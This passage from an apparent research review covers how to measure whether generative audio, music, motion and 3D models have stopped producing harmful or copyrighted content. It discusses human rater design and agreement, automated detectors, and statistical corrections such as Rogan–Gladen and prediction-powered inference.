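Both methods damaged the music they were supposed to preserve more than the music they were supposed to forget. FAD rose by 16% on the forget set but roughly doubled on the retain set. KL on the forget set fell slightly, when unlearning should have raised it, and CLAP fell only with random labelling. Kim and colleagues conclude that neither method is effective for this task.

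Even a higher FAD on the forget set would not have shown that the model had forgotten the tracks. A model trained without 500 random tracks could still generate good music from their descriptions, just as the retrained VoiceBox could still copy the missing speakers. Its scores would probably be close to the unedited model's. A retain set of other Pond5 tracks would have made a fairer comparison, because it would have shown whether the edit affected the chosen 500 more than similar music from the same library.

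None of the three scores can isolate the influence of one artist or one work. FAD compares whole collections, so a single copied melody among 500 outputs would barely change it. The CLAP score compares the music with its description, and a new folk song can fit "gentle acoustic folk" as well as a copied one. KL compares each output with a particular track, but only through broad labels, so two unrelated pop songs with similar instruments could get nearly the same label probabilities.

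A similarity search would test for copying more directly. A tester would embed short segments of every output and every forgotten track, find the closest matches, and have people listen to them for shared melodies. The search also needs a comparison set of similar tracks that were not in the model's training data. If the outputs are no closer to the forgotten tracks than to the comparison tracks, the search has found no copying that the encoder can detect. The comparison tracks would provide a baseline, as the pairs of different speakers did with their average of 0.09.

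Even a good similarity search doesn't measure influence. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* that a track can shape a model's output without resembling it, and that earlier work found some similar tracks had a negative influence. To test influence for each chosen prompt, they removed the 10% of training segments that an attribution method ranked as most influential, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with removing a random 10%.

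For the small version of MusicGen, the targeted removal of 3,000 ten-second segments made the original outputs less likely, by up to about 0.7% per audio token beyond the change for related outputs. This difference adds up over a clip with many tokens, but the influence of a single song would usually be much smaller and hard to separate from random variation between training runs. Genre is not a good substitute for influence. When Han and colleagues grouped outputs by the training segments that influenced them, two outputs in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

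### Suppressing other kinds of sound

Very little has been published on making text-to-audio models stop producing sounds such as screams or gunfire. The audio and music methods in Sarwar and colleagues' survey reduce evidence of a speaker's identity, suppress memorised transcripts or remove licensed music.

Some of these sounds could be nearly as easy to test as voices if developers chose narrower targets. For gunshots, a tester could run a classifier on labelled recordings of gunfire, fireworks and slamming doors, then publish how well its scores separate the gunfire from the other sounds. "Disturbing sound" has no equivalent set of correct labels, because whether a sound is disturbing depends on who is listening and what they believe they are hearing.

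## Asking people whether an output is harmful

Nobody has a set of correct labels for disturbing sounds, so researchers have to ask listeners. In the voice test by Kim and colleagues, listeners could compare each output with a recording of the real speaker. A listener deciding whether a scream is harmful has nothing to compare it with, so the answer depends more on the question asked, the other clips in the test and the listener's experience.

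### Toxic sounds in TTA-Bench

*TTA-Bench* is the fullest example in audio. It collected 118,314 human annotations of ten text-to-audio models, but only 6,714 concern toxicity, and the rest are quality scores. The 300 toxicity prompts are split evenly across five categories. The researchers adapted half of these prompts from I2P, replacing scenery such as cliffs with descriptions of volume, pitch and tone.

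Five raters gave the clips a code of 0, 1 or 2. The codes stand for toxic, non-toxic and uncertain, so they don't measure severity. The table gives the percentage of clips that the raters judged toxic:

| Model | Hate | Violence and self-harm | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal activity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 82 | 88 | 88 | 92 | 85 | 87.0 |
| AudioLDM | 83 | 70 | 43 | 80 | 72 | 69.7 |
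| AudioLDM 2 | 95 | 92 | 70 | 87 | 85 | 85.7 |
| Auffusion | 92 | 92 | 78 | 97 | 92 | 90.0 |
| MAGNeT | 97 | 98 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 94.0 |
| Make-An-Audio | 97 | 92 | 88 | 92 | 90 | 91.7 |
| Make-An-Audio 2 | 87 | 85 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 86.0 |
| Stable Audio Open | 97 | 90 | 67 | 90 | 78 | 84.3 |
| Tango | 95 | 95 | 70 | 90 | 75 | 85.0 |
| Tango 2 | 100 | 95 | 85 | 98 | 97 | 95.0 |

The average is 87%, so most of these prompts would be eligible for a suppression test on most of the models. The rate was almost the same for the adapted prompts (87.7%) and the ones written for sound (85.9%).

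*TTA-Bench* suggests that differences between models reflect their ability to filter content, but some models may be worse at generating human voices. In a separate test using prompts about people making sounds, software could not recognise a man's or a woman's voice in 75% of AudioLDM's clips and 38% of Stable Audio Open's, the two highest figures. These two models have the lowest rates for sexual content, which consists largely of moans and heavy breathing.

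A high toxicity rate is ambiguous too, because under the raters' instructions, chaotic noise and strange low-frequency sounds count as toxic if they are frightening. Tango 2 and MAGNeT have nearly the same toxicity rate, but on the benchmark's main prompts, general raters gave Tango 2 the best sound quality of the ten models (6.01 out of 10) and MAGNeT the worst (4.06). Their similar rates might therefore reflect convincing screams from Tango 2 and unpleasant noise from MAGNeT.

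Raters could label a clip "uncertain" when it was too noisy to classify, and the toxicity rate counts such clips as not toxic. An intervention that garbled every scream could therefore lower the rate if raters found the results unclear, or leave it high if they found them frightening. Publishing the share of each label would help distinguish these cases.

### Crowd and expert scores for quality

*TTA-Bench* also shows how much a quality score can depend on who gives it. Ten general raters and three women from music schools scored the clips from 1 to 10, with three people from each group rating each clip. The scores below are for two models on the main prompts and on a second set that describes unusual combinations of sounds:

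| Model and prompts | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM, main prompts | 5.25 | 3.44 |
| AudioLDM 2, main prompts | 5.29 | 6.84 |
| AudioLDM, unusual sounds | 5.82 | 6.16 |
| AudioLDM 2, unusual sounds | 5.56 | 5.07 |

On the main prompts, the crowd heard almost no difference between AudioLDM and AudioLDM 2, while the experts put AudioLDM 2 ahead by 3.4 points. On the unusual sounds, the experts preferred AudioLDM by 1.1 points. With only three experts, it is hard to tell whether the models differ that much between prompts or the experts' standards shifted.

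*TTA-Bench* concludes that musicians and general listeners generally agree on quality, because their average scores across the ten models did not differ significantly (p = 0.29). But two groups can have the same average and rank the models in opposite orders. The rank correlation between the groups was 0.59 for quality, 0.36 for fit to the prompt and 0.86 for usefulness. If a developer reports that an edited audio model sounds as good as before, it matters a lot whether musicians or general listeners judged it.

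### Krippendorff's alpha

For toxicity, two raters labelled each clip independently, and if they disagreed, others joined until one label had a majority. *TTA-Bench* reports no agreement statistic for these labels. The usual choice would be *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The observed disagreement, D_o, is how often two labels for the same clip differ. The expected disagreement, D_e, is how often two labels drawn at random from all the clips would differ. Alpha is therefore 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. On a severity scale, large differences count more than small ones.

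Suppose two raters label ten clips and disagree on two of them, so D_o is 0.2. If they agree that seven clips are harmful and one is harmless, the 20 labels consist of 16 "harmful" and 4 "harmless". Two labels drawn at random differ with probability

D_e = 2 × 16 × 4 / (20 × 19) = 0.337

and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.337 = 0.41. If the raters instead agree on four harmful and four harmless clips, the labels split evenly, D_e rises to 0.526 and alpha is 0.62. The raters agree on 80% of clips in both cases, but when nearly everything is harmful, chance alone produces a lot of agreement.

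The published totals for *TTA-Bench* put rough limits on its alpha. The 3,000 clips received two labels each, plus 714 extra labels in total. With five raters available, a disputed clip needed one to three extra labels, so the first two raters disagreed on 238 to 714 clips (8% to 24%). If about 87% of all labels were "toxic", chance would produce disagreement on about 23% of clips. Alpha could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to 0.65, and the lower half of that range seems more likely because one extra label usually settles a dispute. Raters may well have been able to tell toxic clips from harmless ones, but the set has too few harmless clips to test this well.

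### What raters see

If raters know the prompt, they may judge it instead of the output. *TTA-Bench* lists only the audio as the input for its toxicity labels. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt, and analysed 5,372 comments. Although instructed to prioritise the image, many raters also judged the prompt, including one who wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is."

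A prompt can also make an image seem less harmful. For "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters marked the image as violent, but some commented that the red was supposed to be paint and that anyone without the description would take it for blood. In a suppression test, the opposite error is more likely, because someone who has just read "a man punches another man" will probably see a punch in a vague arm movement. This would make a successful intervention look like a failure.

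Raters need to see the prompt if they are asked how well an output matches it. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) showed it beside each pair of skeleton animations because one question asked which motion matched the description better. A tester who also wants raters to judge harm can ask about harm first and then reveal the prompt.

Raters also shouldn't know which model made an output, because they might favour clips from the "safe" model. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) provides some evidence that what raters know about an item can strongly affect its score. It describes listening tests that included recordings without their high frequencies, some of which served as "anchors", deliberately poor items that mark the low end of the scale. One group of listeners, whose training had explicitly mentioned anchors, scored the same kind of damage much lower when it appeared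 as an anchor. The paper attributes this to the training, although the surrounding items also differed.

Even without labels, raters can guess which version is which if they see both. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) avoided this by showing each rater 23 clips, each in only one of its three versions. The versions rotated between groups of raters so that each was rated equally often. No more than two clips in a row came from the same source. Raters could not answer until 85% of the clip had played. This rule is useful for rating violence because a punch may come at the end.

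The same rotation would work for edited and unedited models, but if only the edited model produces frozen figures, raters will soon learn to recognise it. Adding some frozen or jerky motions from other sources would make that harder.

Researchers can measure raters' mistakes if the test includes items with known answers. *TTA-Bench* repeated 30 clips in its quality test and accepted a rating if the two scores differed by no more than two points. This checks consistency, but a rater can be consistently wrong. *Think Before You Move* (2025), a study of text-to-motion models, inserted messages telling participants to select the motion on the right. All 38 participants passed, which confirms that they were paying attention but not that they would notice a punch in a generated motion.

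To check that, a tester could hide real recordings of punches, waves and stretches among the generated motions. The answers would give the raters' sensitivity and specificity, which the tester needs to correct the final estimate. Given the anchor result, the instructions shouldn't mention these recordings.

### What raters are asked

Asking raters "what happens here?" before "is it harmful?" helps to separate harmful content from technical faults. The evidence for this order is indirect, but raters' tendency to confuse the two is well documented. The raters recruited by Wang, Díaz and colleagues often described distorted faces as disturbing, and one thought that a distorted face indicated pain. Raters might likewise label a motion as harmful because an edited model has twisted a figure's arm into an impossible position. If the rater first writes "he reaches out and his elbow bends backwards",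 the tester can see that the rater is describing a fault and not a punch.

A description also separates what happened from whether it is acceptable. A tester could then count every kick, or only kicks aimed at another person, without collecting new ratings.

Harm ratings can depend on whose opinion the question asks for. The same raters answered both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a scale from 0 to 4. Men's average was 0.77 for the first question and 1.13 for the second, and women's was 0.98 and 1.21. Men's averages differed by 0.36 between the two questions, more than men and women differed on either one. If a suppression study changed the wording between its "before" and "after" tests, researchers could easily mistake the resulting shift for an effect of the intervention.

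Even when raters answer separate questions about harm and quality, their judgment of one may still influence their judgment of the other. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2020 GENEA Challenge, a shared test of models that generate gestures to accompany speech. Raters judged how well the gestures fitted the speech, with instructions to ignore how human the motion looked. Even so, ratings of fit and human-likeness had a correlation above 0.5, and models that did not use the speech at all got fairly high scores for fitting it.

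The organisers solved this by changing what raters see and hear. Raters judge realism by watching clips without sound. They judge how well motion fits speech by comparing two clips of the same model's motion, one with the right speech and one with unrelated speech, so the quality of the motion can't explain their choice. None of the 26 recent papers that Nagy and colleagues reviewed used this method or any other control for motion quality when testing fit.

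A similar design could work for harm. Raters would see two outputs from the same edited model, one for a violent prompt and one for a safe prompt, and choose the more violent. If they choose the output for the violent prompt only about half the time, the edit has probably removed the violence. This works only if the edit damages both outputs equally, so it wouldn't suit SafeMo's gated version, which changes the model much more for prompts it classifies as unsafe.

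Raters also need to know the context, or they will invent one. Some raters in the image study assumed unidentified flags were American and imagined a story behind an animal on a road. De Matteis and colleagues call motion "toxic" if it shows violence, self-harm or other actions that someone could consider unethical or dangerous. A rater given only that definition would have to decide whether a taekwondo kick counts. Clearer instructions might say: "This figure will appear in an exercise app for children. Nobody else is in the scene." A developer with several uses in mind could ask about each separately.

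### Rating scales and paired comparisons

Researchers often have people rate outputs from 1 to 5 and report the average, called the *mean opinion score*. This score depends heavily on what else is in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with ratings of 187 speech systems, including some natural speech, then had new listeners rate only the best half, the best quarter and so on, down to the top 11.

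In the original test, no listener gave any of the top 11 systems a score of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points, the largest drop. Cooper and Yamagishi call this tendency to use the whole scale, whatever the listeners hear, *range-equalizing bias*. Part of the 1.28-point drop may have another cause, because they suspect that the system's original ranking was unreliable. High scores were still the most common, so listeners kept some sense of absolute quality.

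The same thing seems to happen as a field improves. Tacotron 2, a speech system, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that the listeners, sentences and settings all differed, so the decline is only suggestive.

Harm ratings probably also depend on what else the rater sees. A shove may look mild among stabbings and violent among people waving. If one group of raters sees only the unedited model's outputs and another sees only the edited model's, the few shoves that remain after the edit could get high scores because the other outputs are harmless. The study would then understate the improvement. Mixing both models' outputs in one session avoids this problem. Fixed anchor items don't reliably prevent it, because earlier experiments found that scores shifted with the other items even when the anchors stayed the same.

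However, mixing in extreme items can hide differences between similar ones. The original 187-system test found a significant difference for only two of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, while a test restricted to those 11 found significant differences for 25. A tester choosing between two interventions that both remove most of the violence may therefore need a second session without the obvious stabbings.

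In a paired comparison, raters see two outputs and choose one. Nagy and colleagues recommend this for gestures because it is easier for raters and gives more consistent answers. They let raters express a strong or weak preference. But a paired comparison shows only which output is more harmful, not whether either is acceptable. If an edit turned every stabbing into a punch, raters might prefer the edited model's output every time, although it would still be violent. Measuring how much harm remains therefore requires asking raters directly about each output, even though paired comparisons are better for detecting a change.

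### Stick figures, bodies and objects

A generated motion has to be shown on a body before people can rate it. *Reality Check* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of body matters by showing the same gestures on seven bodies, from a stick figure to a realistic character made of Gaussians. Each of 180 people saw one type of body and rated how human the motion looked.

Recorded human motion scored 2.65 standard deviations higher than generated motion on the realistic character and 0.88 higher on the stick figure. In a further experiment, 164 people compared silent videos of recorded and generated motion side by side. The difference was clearer on the realistic character and on a textured body mesh than on the stick figure, with no significant difference in clarity between the character and the mesh.

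These people judged naturalness, not violence, but a rendering that hides errors in movement could also hide the details that distinguish a punch from a reach. If so, raters watching stick figures would miss some of the violence left after an edit. Several of the gesture studies that Nagy and colleagues reviewed still use stick figures, and *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* had people rate skeletons.

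A plain body mesh seems a reasonable default for judging whether generated motion is harmful, because a realistic character may skew the answers. Du and colleagues found that generated motion looked eerier than recorded motion on most of the human-like bodies, but not on the stick figure. Image raters have treated uncanny distortions as harmful, so people might label a clumsy but innocent movement harmful merely because a realistic person performs it. People also found generated gestures harder to understand on the realistic character than on a mannequin or an untextured mesh. Repeating some of the clips with another body would show whether the answers depend on the body.

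How the character's face is shown also matters. In an earlier experiment with 131 people, a frozen face made the character seem less human and an opaque mask distracted viewers. Blurring the face worked best. Blurring would probably help in a violence test too, because an angry expression could make an ordinary gesture look like a threat.

HumanML3D has no finger joints, so whoever renders its motions has to decide whether a hand is open or clenched. A held object could change raters' judgments even more than the hand's shape, since the same downward swing looks like carpentry with a hammer and like an attack with a knife. Du and colleagues did not test objects, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it would be easy to measure by rendering a few dozen swings with an empty hand, a hammer and a knife. If a game character will hold a sword, raters should see the motion rendered with it.

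### Careless raters and real disagreement

Raters may disagree because some aren't paying attention or because they hold different views about harm. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind of disagreement noise and the second signal. Clearer instructions and better checks can reduce noise, but they won't make people share the same values.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on visual harm, using scores from the same image study. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each image, and the main results leave out raters who failed attention checks. Agreement was still low, at 0.24 on a scale like alpha. It would probably be higher for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately favoured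 images on which trained safety raters had disagreed.

The differences between groups were real but modest. When a woman and a man rated the same image for personal harm, the woman gave the higher score with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups. The gaps were smaller when raters judged harm to others.

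Small differences like these can still change a safety verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else would pass. The pattern was weaker for violent images, but South Asian and Black panels still flagged some that others passed.

One study used a method from *GRASP* (2023) to measure how far a group shares a view of its own. It divided the agreement within the group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, compared with 0.98 for men as a whole. Carelessness can't easily explain a high ratio, because careless raters don't agree with their own group either.

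Identifying careless raters by their distance from the average is risky, because people with unusual views can also be far from it. Those people are usually consistent, whereas careless raters contradict their own earlier answers and miss obvious control items. *TTA-Bench* adjusted the quality scores of raters who strayed more than four points from the mean. Applied to harm, such a rule could remove the people most affected by a sound. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead uses a statistical model to estimate how reliable each rater is while preserving differences between groups.

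Experts also disagree about what is harmful. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts rating the safety of AI responses about mental health disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores can't resolve that. Experts and the public may also differ on what counts as unsafe. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that people disagreed less about violent and sexual images than about other kinds, but that experts rated some violent images unsafe that a diverse group of raters considered safe.

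Detecting such differences between groups of raters requires far more raters than audio and motion studies normally have. *DICES Dataset* (2023) includes a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each with safety ratings from more than 100 people, but does not establish how many raters are enough. *TTA-Bench* used five toxicity raters, too few to estimate group differences. A developer with a small budget can at least state who the raters were and publish each person's labels, so that others can see whether a 60% majority came from random errors or from two groups that consistently disagree.

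### The effect on raters

Rating toxic output means watching or listening to a lot of it. If the five raters in *TTA-Bench* shared the work equally, each would have labelled about 1,340 clips, or nearly four hours of sound at ten seconds per clip. About 87% of the clips were toxic. At 0.45 yuan per clip, the raters would have earned roughly 600 yuan each. The labelling procedure limited exposure somewhat, since it needed 6,714 labels instead of the 15,000 required for all five people to rate every clip. But if the first two raters made the same mistake, nobody else heard the clip.

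Rastogi and colleagues gave each rater much less work. Each rater saw about 50 images, took 37 minutes on average and earned $22.50. Raters first saw only the prompt and could then view the image or skip it. The instructions encouraged breaks and listed sources of psychological support. Raters still mentioned fear 233 times and sadness 62 times in their comments, and some worried that particular images could trigger trauma.

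Showing raters the prompt first protects them, but it can't be done if the prompt has to be hidden from them. A general warning, such as "some clips contain screams or gunfire", would be a compromise because it doesn't reveal what any one clip is supposed to contain. Warnings matter especially for sound, because raters can look away from an image but will have heard a scream before they can stop the clip. Starting at a low volume would also help, provided the volume is the same for clips from the edited and unedited models.

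Researchers can also rate the outputs themselves. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a study of safety in text responses, three authors checked an automatic judge's labels, knowing in advance how sensitive the material was. They reclassified 11.3% of the responses the judge had labeled unsafe. This approach spares outsiders from seeing harmful material, but researchers usually hope their own method will perform best, so it is even more important that they don't know which model produced each output.

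Letting raters skip outputs can bias the result, because the outputs they skip are probably the worst ones. Suppose 100 outputs from the unedited model include 40 harmful ones, and raters skip 10 of those. The measured rate is then 30 out of 90, or 33%, instead of 40%. If 10 of the edited model's 100 outputs are harmful but milder, and nobody skips them, its measured rate is still 10%. The study would report a 70% reduction when the true figure is 75%. Reporting the number of skips for each model lets readers see how large this error could be.

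## From imperfect detectors and limited ratings to an estimate of remaining harm

People can judge a few hundred outputs, while a detector can check many thousands but makes mistakes. A developer can combine the two by running the detector on every output and using people's labels to measure how often it is wrong. How much this helps depends on how well the detector agrees with people on the edited model's outputs.

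### Detectors for sound

AudioGuard, released in April 2026, is probably the most developed detector for harmful sound. One component, SoundGuard, scores the waveform directly, from 0 to 1, for cues such as gunfire, screams of distress and sexual sounds. The other, ContentGuard, transcribes any speech and classifies the text. Written rules combine their outputs, so a service could block a celebrity's voice only when the speech contains misinformation.

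The accompanying test set, AudioSafetyBench, has 13,535 English clips. Its harmful sounds come from public recordings and sound-effect libraries, and it includes difficult harmless cases, such as a siren in a film. On clips without speech, *AudioGuard* reports an accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3 and 72.0% for GPT-Audio, two general models used as judges.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the general models because their instructions were to name the speaker and classify the "content safety", with no mention of sounds such as screams or breaking glass. The scores are also inconsistent. Another table lists Gemini 3 at only 57.3% on the same clips, although both tables should measure the same thing when there is no speech.

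For a suppression test, the bigger problem is that accuracy alone doesn't determine sensitivity or specificity. If half the clips were harmful, an accuracy of 87.6% could mean a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, or a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. In the second case, the detector would flag 20% of the outputs of a perfectly safe model. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut AudioGuard's accuracy on non-speech clips to 62.9%, and lowering it to 0.1 cut accuracy to 53.2%.

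The benchmark also keeps only clips on which all three annotators agreed, which excludes the half-garbled screams that an edited model might produce. Running SoundGuard on the 3,000 generated clips that people labelled for *TTA-Bench* would be a better test for this purpose. It would give a good estimate of SoundGuard's sensitivity on generated sound, but a rougher estimate of its specificity, because only about 13% of those clips were not toxic.

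### Judges of motion

For motion, the most promising judges are vision-language models, which take images or video and answer questions about them. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NextMotionQA*, showed rendered motions to one such model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, and asked how realistic they looked and how well they matched their prompts. They then compared its answers with people's. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

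| Kind of prompt | Clips | Same answer as people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 20 | 80% | 0.70 |
| Several actions in a row | 50 | 56% | 0.35 |
| Movements of particular body parts | 20 | 40% | 0.10 |

Many violent prompts are of the second kind, such as one about a man who "dodges and then punches". On those prompts the judge ranked the generators in the same order as people did, but there were only three to rank. The judge was much less reliable on single clips.

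Cao and colleagues did not ask about violence, so a developer would still need to find out how often the judge fails to detect a punch. Their clips also exclude contact between two people and the handling of objects.

Contact and objects often make a scene violent. Rudnik and colleagues, who used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B to judge video, treat violence as a property of the whole scene, including the weapon, any injuries and the surroundings. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026), which describes a public-safety camera system, also cites these models' ability to tell a weapon from a phone as an advantage. HumanML3D motions contain neither contact nor objects, so a model judging rendered clips of them loses much of this advantage.

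Detectors that work on joint positions need no rendering, but *From Skeletons to Semantics* notes that they require retraining for each new class of action. *Action Hints* (2025) reports that existing skeleton-based detectors of abnormal behaviour perform poorly without training data from the setting where they will be used. Its own small detector, which had no such data, did about as well as some that had it. But abnormal behaviour need not be violent, so a detector trained on pedestrians could easily flag a harmless cartwheel.

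### Judges of 3D objects

The best evidence on judges of dangerous objects comes from Liu and colleagues, who had two vision-language models score generated weapons and similar objects from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved harmful features. Each judge saw the original photograph, a rendered view and four images of the surface shape from different sides. Five people also rated 240 of the objects. The rank correlation between a judge's scores and the average human rating ranged from 0.41 to 0.59, depending on the judge and the generator.

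They also damaged some of the objects, for example by filling in the finger holes of a knuckle-duster. The judge's average harm score fell from 4.68 to 4.37 after mild damage and to 3.19 after severe damage. But a developer who counted every score of 3 or more as harmful would still count many of the severely damaged objects.

The judges' instructions would cause two problems in a suppression test. They include each object's name and a statement that the objects come from potentially harmful concepts, which could bias a judge just as seeing the prompt can bias a human rater. They also require the lowest harm score for any object that looks very unlike its photograph, so if an edited model turned a photograph of a knuckle-duster into a usable knife, the judge would have to rate the knife as safe.

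Of the classifiers that examine only geometry, the best overall correctly classified only 67.3% of harmless look-alikes. A much simpler one, based on distances between random pairs of surface points, correctly classified 87.6%. A classifier could therefore have a specificity near 1 on chairs and teapots but still flag a third of toy guns and chunky rings.

Zhao and colleagues treat the rendering, the view layout and the instruction wording as part of the judge. A tester who changes any of them has a new detector and needs to measure its errors again. The CLIP threshold in *3DEditSafe* missed the bloodied face, which shows the risk of skipping that measurement.

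### Correcting the flag rate

If a detector's errors are known, simple algebra can correct for them. Let π be the true share of harmful outputs, and let Se and Sp be the detector's sensitivity and specificity. The detector flags some harmful outputs correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so the share it flags is

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

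This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges and adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which examples to label to shorten that interval.

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are harmful before an intervention and 30% afterwards. The detector has a specificity of 0.95 throughout. If its sensitivity also stayed at 0.8, it would flag 50% of outputs before and 27.5% after, and the correction would recover 60% and 30% exactly.

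Now suppose that the intervention lowers the sensitivity to 0.5:

| | Harmful | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 50.0% |
| After | 30% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 18.5% |

A developer who measured the sensitivity only on the unedited model would correct the second flag rate to (0.185 − 0.05)/0.75, or 18%. These are the resulting estimates of the reduction in harm:

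| Method | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Flag rates | 50% | 18.5% | 63% |
| Correction with the old sensitivity | 60% | 18% | 70% |

The correction makes the answer worse. It fixes the "before" figure, which was too low, but leaves the "after" figure far too low.

Out of every 100 outputs in this example, the detector caught 48 harmful ones and missed 12 before the intervention, then caught 15 and missed 15 afterwards. This drop in sensitivity is quite plausible, because an intervention could remove textbook punches and leave clumsy ones that a person would still recognise. A change in quality can also affect a detector. *AudioGuard*'s accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3% when its developers mixed background noise into speech clips.

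*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. AI judges marked exam answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval for the corrected difference excluded zero, so the result looked convincing.

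A scorer with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer of chatbot answers and found an F1 score of 0.916, which most researchers would accept. But the scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. On 300 matched cases, one kind of prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels. Those labels came from another AI model, so they may also contain errors.

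Crayton also gives an exact formula for the error in a comparison. For each condition, let

b = (1 − Sp)(1 − π) − (1 − Se)π

which is the flag rate minus the true rate. The error in the measured difference is b for one condition minus b for the other. In the example, b is −10 points before the intervention and −11.5 points after, so the flag rate falls by 31.5 points when harm falls by 30. The drop in percentage points is nearly right because the two errors almost cancel, even though the percentage reduction is badly wrong. A developer can't count on such luck.

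Very low flag rates are the hardest to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI judges that check automated transaction agents and miss about four in five defects. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. If it flags none, the true rate could be almost anything. The same applies to a motion detector that nobody has tested on the edited model.

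The solution is to have people label a sample of the edited model's outputs. With the new sensitivity of 0.5, the correction gives (0.185 − 0.05)/0.45 = 30%, which is right. However, a smaller denominator magnifies any error in the flag rate more. Fiedler corrected the two language models separately and got an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

### Prediction-powered inference

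Once people have labelled some of the edited outputs, *prediction-powered inference* can use those labels more directly. It takes the detector's flag rate and corrects it by the detector's average error on the labelled outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that the resulting confidence intervals are valid however bad the detector is.

Let f be 1 if the detector flags an output and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if people call it harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

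(average of f over all outputs) + (average of y − f over a random labelled subset)

Suppose the edited model has generated 20,000 motions and the detector flags 18.5% of them. People label a random 200:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 30 |
| Harmless | 7 | 133 |

The detector missed 30 harmful motions and flagged seven harmless ones, so the average of y − f is (30 − 7)/200 = 0.115. The estimate is 0.185 + 0.115 = 0.30, which is the true rate, and it requires no assumption about the detector's sensitivity.

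The 95% interval runs from 24% to 36%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, because 20,000 outputs are enough to estimate the flag rate precisely. If a tester repeated this on the unedited model with another 200 labels, the estimated reduction would be 50%, with an interval from about 38% to 59%. That interval excludes both earlier wrong estimates, 63% and 70%.

The detector adds little precision here. The 200 labels alone would give 60/200, also 30%, with an interval of ±6.4 points, and adding the detector narrows it to ±5.8. A detector that flagged 18.5% of outputs at random would widen the interval to ±8.3, because its errors would only add noise.

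*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by multiplying f by a weight, λ, wherever f appears. The weight depends on how well the detector agrees with people, and is close to zero if the detector is useless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that for any fixed λ the estimate remains correct on average, even if the detector is biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63, which narrows the interval to ±5.4 points. Without a detector, people would have to label about 280 motions to get the same precision, so the detector saves about 80 labels, but people still have to label the other 200 motions.

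The labelled subset has to be random. If people check only the flagged outputs, they will find the seven false alarms but none of the 30 misses. A set of hard cases is misleading too. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of 0.669 on a sample chosen to be difficult, compared with 0.916 on the balanced one.

Even a proper random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler advises caution about every estimate when the judge is that poor.

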